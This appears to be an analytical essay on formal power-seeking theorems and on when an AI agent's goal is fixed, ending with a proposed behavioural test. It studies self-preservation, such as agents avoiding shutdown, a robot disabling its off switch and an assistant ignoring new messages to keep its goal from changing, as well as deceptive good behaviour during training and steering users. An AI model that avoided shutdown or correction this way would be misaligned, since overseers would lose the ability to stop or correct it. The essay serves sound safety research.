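Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state where the agent could stay forever. For any goal, at least as many of its permutations make it optimal to end up elsewhere as make it optimal to end up in that state. If the agent could settle in at least three such states, then for some goals strictly more permutations make it optimal to end up elsewhere.

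Shutdown is a state of this kind, and the agent can't leave it, so an agent that will end up elsewhere must never enter it. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. Their example is Pac-Man, where one step into a ghost ends the game and the other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns within reach. The result holds even though most of the reward functions it covers don't resemble the game's score.

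In a simple example, an agent can settle in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and ten different rewards are assigned to those states in every possible way. Shutdown gets the largest reward in only a tenth of the arrangements, while a state where the agent stays on gets it in the other nine tenths. In the arrangements that favor shutdown, the agent's goal is to shut down, so it goes straight there.

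The corollary also has limits unrelated to timing. It describes where agents end up, not how they get there, so a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever may still pass through it. It also applies only in the limit of perfect patience, as the discount rate approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous in the discount rate, so an action that strictly seeks POWER in the limit also does so when the rate is close enough to 1. They leave a matching result for average optimality to future work.

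### When the average and the majority disagree

In the examples so far, the action that leads to more POWER is also the one that most goals favour. In this invented case with three equally likely goals, they are different actions. The figures are the most the agent can get under each goal after going left or right.

| Goal | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0 | 3 |
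| Average | 0.67 | 1.6 |

Two of the three early-draw agents go left, because each knows its goal and left gives it 0.1 more reward. The late-draw agent doesn't yet know its goal, so it goes right, which has a two-in-three chance of losing it 0.1 and a one-in-three chance of gaining it 3. It would accept a reduction in reward of up to 0.93 to go right. Someone who used the average rewards to predict what the early-draw agents do would be wrong about two of the three.

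This doesn't contradict Proposition 6.9, because the proposition concerns most members of an orbit and the table describes a single distribution. Swapping the table's two columns reverses the direction of both the majority and the average.

Turner and colleagues give an example in an appendix to show that optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition. An agent can go north or north-east. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the discount rate approaches 1. The northern state has POWER 3/4 and the north-eastern one has 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of goals, so for most goals the optimal policy goes to the state with less POWER. They attribute this to optimality probability following the median of optimal value, while POWER follows the mean.

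From the northern state, the agent can reach every long-run pattern worth having that it can reach from the north-eastern state, and at least one more. So no goal does worse in the long run if the agent goes north. If most goals favour north-east, it must be because of what happens before the agent settles into a long-run pattern.

That loss is limited, while the gain from a better final outcome recurs at every later step, so the total gain grows without bound as the discount rate approaches 1. A patient enough late-draw agent will therefore always go north, even though two-thirds of early-draw agents get no such gain from going north.

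Turner and colleagues prove more generally that an action can lead to more POWER for most distributions without being optimal for most of them. In one situation they describe, an agent faces a fork whose branches lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, and one set contains a copy of the other. The branch with the larger set then tends both to have more POWER and to be average-optimal. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

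### Parameters in place of goals

All these results are about optimal policies, which training seldom produces. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli drop the optimality assumption and consider any procedure that takes a parameter and returns the probabilities of various outcomes. The parameter might be a utility function, the reward function that designers use in training, or just a number.

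The simplest case is Pac-Man with three possible endings: death by ghost, an apple or a cherry. If the parameter is a utility function with values 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign the values to the endings. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in four, so a utility maximiser stays alive under two-thirds of the assignments. Each assignment that favours death has two partners that favour survival, made by swapping death's value with the apple's or the cherry's.

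Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if permuting its parameter in this way redirects it from the first set to the second. If every parameter that leads to the first set has $n$ partners of its own that lead to the second, then in every orbit at least $n$ times as many parameters favour the second set as favour the first. This strengthens the 2021 results, which guaranteed only that at least as many parameters favour the larger set as the smaller one.

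The argument doesn't require the procedure to have a goal. In one example, the procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to survival, even though the procedure has no goal and never acquires one. A procedure that chooses death whatever its parameter isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Whether most parameter settings make an agent keep its options open depends on what the parameter assigns values to. Suppose a player in Montezuma's Revenge has five first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the parameter assigns values to the moves, four-fifths of first choices will be moves other than climbing down, and the player will usually die. If it assigns values to later outcomes, most settings make the player climb down, because most outcomes require it to be alive. The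 tendency to keep options open therefore arises in procedures that choose moves by their consequences.

With trained systems, designers first choose a reward function and run the training, and then the resulting policy acts. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. They note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, couldn't explore well enough to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. No choice of reward would have trained it to leave, so it wasn't retargetable in that respect. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, since an algorithm is good partly because people can direct it at many tasks.

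In every case the parameter is settled before the decision, so the theorem doesn't rely on drawing it afterwards. It's less clear that the agent *knows* its goal in advance, because the theorem also covers agents that have no goal. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into a capable agent. They use POWER only to describe behaviour from the outside. They say a trained policy seeks power when it moves towards states with high optimal value, averaged over many reward functions. The policy need not compute that average or aim to increase it.

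### Random agents and the size of their options

Tarsney asks a similar question without using Markov decision processes. He thinks the earlier theorems, including Krakovna and Kramár's, assume too much about what agents want by having them maximize a discounted sum of rewards collected at each step. His agents face a finite decision tree and care only about the final outcome. As before, they know their goals from the start.

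Tarsney's "random agent" has a utility function that comes from a probability distribution meeting three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely, every region of possible utility functions has some chance of containing the agent's, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The agent is random only from the perspective of someone trying to predict it, whose ignorance of its final goals Tarsney uses these conditions to represent.

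He then proposes four ways in which one position can give more power than another. In the first two, which came up earlier, the larger set of lotteries either contains the smaller one (inclusion) or extends it in every direction (interiority). The other two apply the same comparisons after permuting the outcomes. Permuted inclusion requires the larger set to contain only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, which is close to what Turner and colleagues mean by a copy.

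Each permuted relation gives a weaker prediction of a random agent's choice than its plain counterpart. Under permuted interiority, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set, as it is under plain inclusion. Permuted inclusion guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one.

Tarsney shows why with a choice among lotteries over three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between a lottery with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and another with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into one of the two available from going down, so down has more power in the permuted sense. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second still goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference would go down even without the extra lottery.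 The two preferences are equally likely.

Late-draw agents would all go down rather than split evenly. Before such an agent learns its utility function, it values the lottery from going up the same as the first of the two lotteries from going down, and the second adds a chance of doing better. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, that chance adds 1/36 to the agent's expected utility, and the agent would give up as much as that to go down. The same reasoning applies to every case of permuted inclusion. Under Tarsney's first condition, relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the value of the best lottery in a set, averaged over possible goals. Adding a lottery that some goals strictly prefer to everything else in the set must raise that average. Late-draw agents would therefore always choose the larger set, while the agents Tarsney studies may divide equally.

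### Where the timing makes no difference

Under interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes gets strictly more from the larger set. The average over their goals is then also higher for the larger set, whatever the weights, so the early-draw agents and the late-draw agent all make the same choice. In the three-goal table, the average could favor a different choice from the majority of goals only because going right was worse under some goals, which doesn't happen here.

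The agent may still be willing to give up more under one timing than the other, as it was at the fork. An agent that never learns its goal may be indifferent, because averaging over Tarsney's random goals gives every outcome the same value.

Tarsney connects these cases to some of the intermediate aims on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results if it does nothing more. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then surviving keeps that lottery available, and usually many others. He makes a similar argument for free information and, more tentatively, for all-purpose resources such as money and energy. He describes these as idealisations, because real options nearly always close off something that the alternative leaves open.

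The clearest case is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position serves any goal better, so an agent with a known goal and an agent without one yet should both choose it if they give up nothing to get it. Near-absolute power is nearly as good, because expected utility changes only slightly when the available lotteries change slightly.

### Why no single ranking of power will do

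Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents choose. His example has $n$ outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate one outcome and get the rest with equal probability. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to $3/(n+2)$ and get each of the others with probability $1/(n+2)$.

With four outcomes, the first position gives three of them a probability of 1/3 each. The second gives one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one terrible outcome can expect a utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants just one outcome can expect 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are of the first kind, and another in which nearly all are of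 the second. So whichever position a measure ranks higher, its ranking is wrong for nearly all agents under one of these distributions.

This result limits POWER, which assigns every state a number and so ranks every pair of states. No such ranking can predict the behavior of fixed-goal agents under every distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions. An observer also needs to know something about where the goals come from, although the agents in both populations already know their own goals.

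### Random desires and choices that lead to more choices

Tarsney was responding in part to sceptics, including David Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns probabilities to the desires she might have. He tells the reader to "think of this as our probability distribution over Sia's desires". Sia has definite desires and acts on them, so here too the goal is fixed before the agent acts.

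Gallow distinguishes the claim that it would be valuable for Sia to *have* power or resources from the claim, often merged with it, that it would be rational for her to *pursue* them. Only the second predicts her behaviour. He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but that he isn't likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. The two halves of Proposition 6.9 differ in a similar way, since POWER measures how good it would be to be in a state and optimality concerns whether to go there.

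His assumptions about Sia's desires are stricter than Tarsney's in one respect, because he treats the value she places on one possible world as independent of the value she places on any other. He also lets her care about which act she chooses, not just its consequences. In a one-off decision, she is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. If she has three or more acts to choose from and her desires follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. That bias has no obvious connection to seeking resources or survival.

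Options start to matter when decisions come in sequence. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait until tomorrow and face the same choice with a different prize. If there are five prizes in all, she takes the first only if she values it most, which has a probability of one-fifth, so she waits with a probability of four-fifths. Gallow, a sceptic about instrumental convergence, concludes that random desires favour choices that allow more choices later. This is the same tendency to preserve options, even though Sia knows from the start which prize she wants.

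He doesn't think this amounts to a drive for survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she lives. Roulette leads to more later choices, so randomly selected desires will often favour it. He also warns that an act can be more likely than each of its rivals and still be unlikely to be chosen.

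### The dispute over whole plans

Gallow considers two ways for Sia to handle a sequence of decisions. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and decides its present step accordingly. A *resolute* agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. He argues that the results for one-off decisions carry over to a resolute Sia, so that for any two plans, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

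He had posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, online for feedback, and its treatment of the resolute case drew an objection. Suppose one plan consists of a million small edits to the world, and another consists of improving technology and then making 999,999 larger edits. Random desires may be equally likely to favour either plan. But the thesis of instrumental convergence is about first steps. Nearly all the plans that turn out to be optimal might begin with improving technology, even if random desires are equally likely to favour either plan in any pair.

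The objector is right about the logic. In the prize example, each of the five complete plans is equally likely to be best, and four of them begin by waiting. Gallow counts plans in the same way to argue that a resolute Sia would wait.

Whether the technology example works depends on the desires. The objector stipulates that improving technology leaves the number of available actions unchanged. If the value of each outcome is independent of every other, as Gallow assumes, improving first has no advantage, because it leaves Sia with no larger a number of complete plans than any other first step. But if Sia wants some quantity as high as possible, improving first can help by letting her make larger edits. If a small edit changes the quantity by 0.01 and a larger one by 0.1, a million steps of small edits raise it by 10,000, while improving first and then making larger edits raises it by almost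 100,000. Every agent that wants the quantity as high or as low as possible should therefore improve first. The objector concedes that the result depends somewhat on how the desires are distributed.

Neither side needs Sia to be unsure of what she wants. Resolute and sophisticated agents differ in when they plan, not in when they learn their goals. A resolute agent chooses its whole plan in advance and a sophisticated one chooses step by step, but each keeps the same desires throughout.

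The table shows when each theorem fixes the agent's goal, and what an agent would do in the same situation if it learned its goal only after its first move.

| Result | When the goal is fixed | What a late-draw agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, Proposition 6.9, POWER half | By arrival in the state whose POWER one measures | Go where POWER is higher, if expected rewards are otherwise equal |
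| Proposition 6.9, optimality half | Before the first action | May go against the majority if a few goals gain a lot |
| Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 | Before the first action | May go against the majority for the same reason |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Parameter set before the decision; there may be no goal | Outside the theorem |
| Tarsney, inclusion | Before the first choice | Choose the larger set |
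| Tarsney's permuted inclusion | Before the first choice | Choose the larger set, even where fixed-goal agents split evenly |
| Tarsney's interiority | Before the first choice | Choose the larger set, as practically every fixed-goal agent does |
| Gallow, taking a prize or waiting | Before the first choice | Wait |

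## Checking when a trained agent's goal is fixed

In a theorem, the mathematician decides when the agent gets its goal. To find this out for a trained system, one has to look at its history, which may include months of training followed by deployment, an instruction, action, and perhaps more instructions.

A simple way to check this is to draw the agent's history as a timeline and mark three things: when the goal is settled, so that nothing later changes what counts as success; when the agent can first act on that goal; and every step that permanently removes an option. An action belongs to a late draw if it removes options before the agent can act on its goal and the agent already cares about serving the goal it will later have.

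Suppose a company trains and ships a delivery robot, then sends it an address at 9:00 each morning. At 8:00 the robot parks in one of two yards, and at 8:30 the gate between them locks. The address is a late draw for the parking decision, because the robot can't change yards once it has the address, but an early draw for everything the robot does after 9:00. If the gate never locked, the robot would still park before it knew the address, but it could correct a bad choice with a short drive.

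The goal can be settled long before the agent can act on it. The dispatcher may have chosen the address the night before, but the choice can't affect the robot's actions until the robot receives the address.

### One objective, learned in training

Worries about power-seeking usually concern an agent that is trained on one objective and then deployed. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the theorem about retargetable procedures to this case.

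The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is best in every state it visited in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent did. When experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end.

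Krakovna and Kramar then assume that the agent has learned one goal from this set, and that training picks the goal uniformly at random. They place the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. The agent never encountered the shutdown state in training, and it can't get back from the new state to any state it did encounter.

Suppose the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could reach and then revisit indefinitely gives a new goal, which is still training-compatible because neither state occurred in training. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other state's reward many times, so shutdown was best under the original goal only if its reward was the larger of the two. After the swap, the state the agent can revisit has the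 larger reward, and shutdown is no longer best.

If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ partners that favour staying on, and no two goals share a partner. So, ignoring ties, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour staying on.

A state counts towards $n$ only if the discount rate is high enough for the agent's discounted visits there to add up to more than one. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, a state two steps away counts when the discount rate is above 0.5, and a state five steps away counts when it is above about 0.72. As the discount rate approaches 1, every state the agent can reach and revisit counts.

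The theorem's guarantee can be far below the true share of goals for which staying on is best. Suppose an agent can either shut down or move in one step to any of three states, where it can stay forever. Rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and the discount rate is 0.9. The theorem guarantees that staying on is best for at least 3/4 of goals. But shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times the largest of the other three, which happens for one goal in 4,000. That figure is so low mainly because shutdown is assumed to give its reward only once. If shutdown gave its reward at every later step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, staying on would be best for exactly 3/4 of goals.

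The agent's goal is settled by the end of training, before the agent chooses whether to shut down, so this is an early draw. The random draw represents what an observer doesn't know. All the goals in the set produce the same behaviour in training, so watching that behaviour can't reveal which one the agent has. An agent whose goal favours shutdown will shut down, however many other goals would have fitted its training.

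If shutdown gives reward at every step, a quarter of the early-draw agents in the example shut down. A late-draw agent, which still expects to learn which of the compatible goals is its own, would always stay on because it could later choose the best of three states. That would give it an average reward of 3/4 per step, compared with 1/2 for shutting down.

### Preferences about unfamiliar states

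This reading depends on the agent having a ranking of states it has never encountered. Once training stops, a network with fixed weights responds to any input in a definite way, apart from deliberate randomness in how it picks actions. Its behaviour in unfamiliar states is therefore fixed even if nobody has observed it, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has fixed preferences among those states.

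The agent might extend something it learned to unfamiliar states, as the CoinRun agent apparently did with the end of the level. Its goal is then fixed before it acts. It might instead be indifferent, giving every unfamiliar state the same positive reward. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, a patient, indifferent agent would still avoid shutdown because it could collect that reward more often by staying on. If shutdown also gave that reward at every step, the agent would have no preference. In either case, it isn't waiting to learn its goal.

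Alternatively, the agent's choices in unfamiliar states might not fit any consistent ranking. There would then be no goal whose timing we could check, and the power-seeking result wouldn't apply.

For one kind of agent, the part of the goal that training leaves open is settled only after the agent acts. This agent treats its own values about unfamiliar things as an open question, expects to answer it, and cares now about acting on the answer. It therefore has a reason to delay shutdown until it has decided. Krakovna and Kramar rule this out by assuming that the agent has already learned a complete reward function. Under that assumption, the agent's values about unfamiliar things are already fixed, even though an observer doesn't know what they are.

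### How much the result assumes

The uniform draw is the most doubtful of the other assumptions. In CoinRun, if every reward function that fits the training were equally likely, the end of an unfamiliar level would be no more attractive than anywhere else in it. The agent still went to the end, so training seems to favour goals that continue familiar patterns.

This could change the share in either direction. With three revisitable states, the guaranteed minimum odds are three to one in favour of staying on. If training were three times as likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown as one that doesn't, those odds would become even. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect the opposite bias. It argues that an agent with misaligned goals may behave well in training because it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour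 earns high reward, which reinforces the misaligned goals that led to it.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative. If the four rewards in the example were −1, −2, −3 and −4, with a discount rate of 0.9, shutdown would be best in every arrangement, because even losing 4 once is better than losing 1 at every step forever.

The assumption that shutdown never occurred in training also matters. If shutdown did occur, its reward may affect which training actions are best, and swapping that reward with another could produce a goal that no longer fits the training. An agent that can return to a familiar source of reward may also have a reason to avoid shutdown that doesn't depend on how many goals are possible.

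*The Veto Variable* (2026) says the result still relies on an idealisation, but one of training-compatibility rather than optimality. It leaves open the empirical question of whether frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. Tarsney's objection that the earlier theorems assume too much about what agents want applies here too, but neither objection is about when the goal is fixed.

### A goal supplied as an input

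Engineers can also build an agent that takes its goal as an input. At the start of each episode (one complete run of a task), they give it a target, such as a square on a map, and the network chooses actions for that target. Training improves the agent's average performance over many targets.

That average looks like the one in POWER, and it is tempting to conclude that the agent learns to act well before it knows its goal. But training is looking for one function $\pi$ that takes both a state and a goal $g$, and it scores that function by

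$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[V_g(\pi(\cdot, g))\big].$$

Because the function's output can depend on the goal, a flexible enough function can reach the best score for every goal, and the highest possible average is $\mathbb{E}_g\big[\max_{\pi} V_g(\pi)\big]$. The maximum is inside the average, so this is an early draw within the episode.

The timing depends on the step at which the network receives the goal. With the same range of training goals, there is a late draw if the engineers hide the goal until after the first move. If they hide it throughout, the network is never shown the goal.

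In an appendix, Turner and colleagues use the same kind of function to measure the power of agents that can't find optimal policies. Given a reward function and a discount rate, their function returns the best policy the agent knows. They then average the value of these policies over reward functions. The policy for each reward function determines all of the agent's actions, including the first.

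A network that receives its goal at the start won't necessarily use it then. A poorly trained one might ignore its target on the first move and take it into account only later. Its best habit at the fork with three outcomes would then be to go right every time, just as a late-draw agent would. The timeline shows when the agent could have used its goal, but finding out when it does use it takes experiments on its behaviour.

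A language model that gets its whole task in the opening prompt has its goal before it acts, like an agent given a target on a map. If each conversation starts afresh, the model's actions in one can't remove options in the next. Once files, memory or access to other machines carry over, what it does during one task may affect a task it hasn't received yet.

### An assistant between instructions

An assistant that keeps running after it finishes a task may tidy files, spend money or reply to messages before its next instruction arrives. If it aims to do whatever its user asks next, the specific goal it will pursue really does arrive after these actions.

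For example, suppose an assistant could delete some old results overnight, saving storage worth 0.1. There is a 20% chance that the morning's task will need them, and recreating them would mean a loss of 1. The expected loss from deleting them is 0.2, which exceeds the 0.1 gain, so the assistant keeps the files. If it had received the instruction the evening before, it would have deleted them four times out of five. Because the instruction arrives after the decision, the assistant preserves an option that most possible instructions don't need.

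The same reasoning doesn't always give the assistant a reason to avoid shutdown. If the user can restart it in the morning with its files intact, being off overnight doesn't remove any of its options. It has a reason to stay on only if shutting down would make it lose something or respond more slowly.

Instructions that change midway are more complicated. Suppose a user asks at ten for a report, then at noon replaces that request with another. The assistant can act on the first request from ten, but until noon it doesn't know whether there will be a second or what it will be.

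Whether the assistant should prepare for a change depends on its goal. Suppose a shortcut would save ten minutes on the report but destroy data that would take an hour to rebuild. An assistant that aims to do whatever its user currently wants should avoid the shortcut if it thinks the chance of needing the data later is above one in six. An assistant that cares only about finishing this report should take the shortcut. For that assistant, the noon request would be a change of goal, and like the paperclip maximiser discussed earlier, it may have a reason to prevent the change, perhaps by not reading new messages until the report is done.

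If instructions never changed during training, both assistants may have behaved identically. "Do what the user currently asks" and "finish the task you were first given" would both fit that training, much as getting the coin and reaching the end of the level did. So an observer may not be able to tell from the training record whether an assistant working before noon is acting before its goal is drawn.

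The late-draw formula also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect which goal it gets. An assistant that earns credit for each completed instruction might try to steer its user towards easy instructions. Its own goal, earning credit, would be fixed, and influencing the user's next request would be a way to pursue it.

### Learning what a user wants

Some agents learn their user's preferences while they act. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know how much the human would value a proposed action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has utility 0.

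*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the same situation with Nature choosing the action's utility, $U$, at the start. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. So the goal is settled before anyone moves, but it can't affect what happens until the human responds.

If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can expect is $\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$. If it waits, and the human always makes the right choice, it can expect $\mathbb{E}[\max\{U,0\}]$. The difference is the value of a late reveal over no reveal, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

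Suppose the action has utility 2 with probability 0.6 and utility −1 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.8. Waiting raises this to 1.2 because the human stops the action when it would do harm, so the robot gains 0.4 by leaving its off switch working.

This robot preserves an option by leaving the switch working, because the human can then stop a harmful action. A late draw can therefore make an agent more willing to be switched off, if the decision to switch it off carries information about the goal. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about $U$ from the press, and waiting could never be better than the best of its other choices.

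Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot can't simply act on its average expectation, as it could if the goal were never revealed, because a human who can switch it off is a source of further information.

The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain of $U$. If it knows that $U$ is 2 and the human never makes mistakes, waiting and acting are equally good. If the human in that case sometimes stops a good action by mistake, the robot does better by disabling the switch. An uncertain robot can tolerate some mistakes. In the example, it should wait as long as the human chooses wrongly less than 25% of the time, assuming the error rate is the same for good and bad actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is quite sure what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge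 of when to stop it.

An assistant that has learned nearly all of its user's preferences is therefore close to the early-draw case, and it has less reason to defer than it did at first. It may still have some reason, because the user may know facts that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly could still choose something disastrous because it lacks information the human has.

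One could also describe the robot as having a fixed goal, "maximise this human's utility", and treat the human's preferences as an unknown fact about the world. This wouldn't change the calculation. The draw is early if the goal is this general description, and late if the goal is the specific reward function the robot needs to choose well.

### When a learned goal rewards having options

Such an assistant may learn a goal that is wrong in a way that affects how it treats options. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sees a user named Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Common methods of learning rewards from choices don't distinguish these two explanations.

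The model has three states. The *common* state has reward 0 and takes a long time to leave. It leads to an *instrumental* state with reward −1, where the agent can stay or move on to a *terminal* goal with a large reward, $M$. After collecting $M$, the agent returns to the common state.

Suppose $M = 20$ and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. Going round the whole cycle earns about 0.19 per step, the most the agent can get. Now suppose the assistant has mistakenly learned that the instrumental state has a reward of 1. Staying there appears to earn 1 per step, while the cycle appears to earn about 0.21, so the assistant stays. It actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

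Marklund and colleagues prove that a common learning method can produce a much larger error than this. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between single steps that connect all the states, and a human who judges each step by its immediate reward plus the future reward it leads to. The learned reward for a state then equals its long-run value, up to a constant. In the example, compared with the common state, the assistant would rate the instrumental state about 18.6 higher and the terminal goal about 19.8 higher, even though the instrumental state's true reward is lower than the common state's.

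The human in that work has one fixed set of goals, but a similar mistake could happen with a human who is still deciding. If Alice keeps money in the bank because she hasn't chosen what to buy, her assistant might conclude that she wants a large balance for its own sake. Alice's saving is a late draw because she settles on a goal after she saves, while the assistant that copies her has an early draw because it already has a settled goal that rewards having options. It could go on saving after Alice has decided what she wants.

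### Exploring before any reward exists

In *reward-free* reinforcement learning, an agent does all its exploring before someone gives it a goal, in the form of a reward function. It then has to work out a good policy from the data it recorded.

Whether exploration closes off any options depends on what happens between exploration and the task. In a common version, the agent returns to the same starting state after each exploratory episode and begins the real task there too, so it can still reach every state it could reach at first. It can lose out only by failing to learn something it will need, so it has no reason to avoid dead ends. It may even have a reason to enter one, including shutdown, to find out what is there. An agent that tried to be in a high-POWER state at every step would avoid dead ends.

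The appendix by Turner and colleagues has an example in which knowledge and position both matter. An agent at a starting point has an enormous number of actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, half of its actions lead to a first outcome and half to a second. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, one leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that tries actions at random will soon find the first, second and fifth outcomes, but will almost certainly miss the third and fourth.

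Suppose each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. An agent that knows nothing about the environment acts at random and averages 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach three of the five outcomes can average 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five can average 5/6.

If the agent can't return to the start, its position when the reward function arrives also matters. With partial knowledge, it should wait on the left, where it can choose between two outcomes and its expected reward is 2/3. On the right, it knows how to reach only one outcome, so its expected reward is 1/2. With full knowledge, it should wait on the right, where the best of three outcomes is worth 3/4 on average. Ordinary POWER is higher on the right in both cases, because it is calculated as if the agent will act optimally once it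 has its goal.

Engineers reward many agents, as they explore, for reaching states the agents find surprising. Such an agent has a fixed goal from the start, even if someone plans to give it another one later. Turner and colleagues cite Atari games as a case where avoiding death helps an agent both to finish the game and to earn its curiosity reward. An agent rewarded for curiosity can stay alive to see more of the game, without anticipating a later goal.

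### If training never draws a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training an agent with a reward doesn't generally produce an agent that wants that reward. A *reward optimiser* trained with reward for eating pizza would rather get the reward without the pizza than eat the pizza without the reward. Turner strongly disagrees with people who expect very capable trained policies to be reward optimisers.

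Turner's reason is easiest to see in policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely when they have led to higher reward than usual. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, but the network needn't represent the reward or try to get it. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which train a policy without giving it a model of the environment to plan with. The essay therefore doesn't cover an agent that takes a reward function as an input and searches for a plan that scores well on it.

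The objection affects how to read the original theorems. In the conference version of their abstract, Turner and colleagues wrote about agents that seek power in pursuit of "the objectives we specify for them". They later changed this to "their objectives", which no longer implies that an agent pursues the reward its designers chose.

Krakovna and Kramar accept part of the objection, since they allow the agent to learn a goal that differs from its training reward. But they still assume that it acts optimally for some reward function in states it has never encountered. Turner and Tadepalli assume less, because their theorem also covers procedures that have no goal.

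If training produces a collection of habits triggered by different situations, there may be no single moment when a goal is drawn. Each habit could have formed gradually over thousands of updates, some strengthening it and others weakening it. The goal would then become fixed over a long stretch of training, with different habits settling at different times.

For a single decision, we can still ask whether the agent is choosing now so as to be well placed for something it expects to want later. Suppose a system tries to finish reports in an office program and to score points in a game. What it pursues changes with the program, but this is a late draw only if its behaviour in the office program already takes the game into account, for example by leaving enough computing time to play. Otherwise, the system may use up the computing time on reports and then play badly, because it had no reason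 to save any while working on them.

An agent without a single early goal doesn't necessarily get its goal after it acts. It may instead have a collection of separate habits, and may care about the future even less consistently than an agent with one fixed goal.

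## Testing whether an agent behaves as if its goal were still open

A timeline of an agent's history shows when it could have started using its goal, but we have to observe its behaviour to learn whether it did. We could test this by putting an agent at the fork with three outcomes many times, with many different goals. The test conditions would differ only in when the agent learns its goal.

### Three conditions and a toll

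Going left leads to A, and going right leads to a choice between B and C. The experimenter draws a few hundred goals, each assigning A, B and C a value between 0 and 1, and runs the agent on every goal three times. In one run the agent sees the values before its first move. In another it sees them just after that move, in time to choose between B and C. In the third it never sees them. The agent always knows which kind of run it is in, how the experimenter draws the values, and the penalty for going right. Its score is the value of the outcome it reaches, minus any penalty.

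By the calculations given earlier, an optimal agent would go right in these shares of runs:

| Fork | Sees goal before first move | Sees goal after it | Never sees goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll 0.1 | 57% | 100% | 0% |
| Toll 0.2 | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Toll 0.2, with A also available on the right | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Toll 0.3 | 38% | 0% | 0% |

An agent still waiting for its goal goes right more often than an informed agent when the toll is 0.1, and less often when it is 0.3. A simple preference for the right-hand road can't produce both differences. For example, an informed agent that got a bonus of 0.1 for going right, whatever its goal, would go right for 67% of goals at the lower toll and 47% at the higher one. Both figures are higher than those for an informed agent without the bonus.

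The two rows for a toll of 0.2 are perhaps the most telling. Offering A on the right as well makes no difference to an informed agent, but it should completely change the choice of an agent that doesn't know its goal yet.

The three conditions use the same goals, so one can also compare runs goal by goal. At a toll of 0.1, an informed agent goes left for 43% of goals. If one of those goals has been drawn but not yet shown, the same agent should go right. Testing a hundred goals would measure how often the informed agent goes right to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 57% from 100%.

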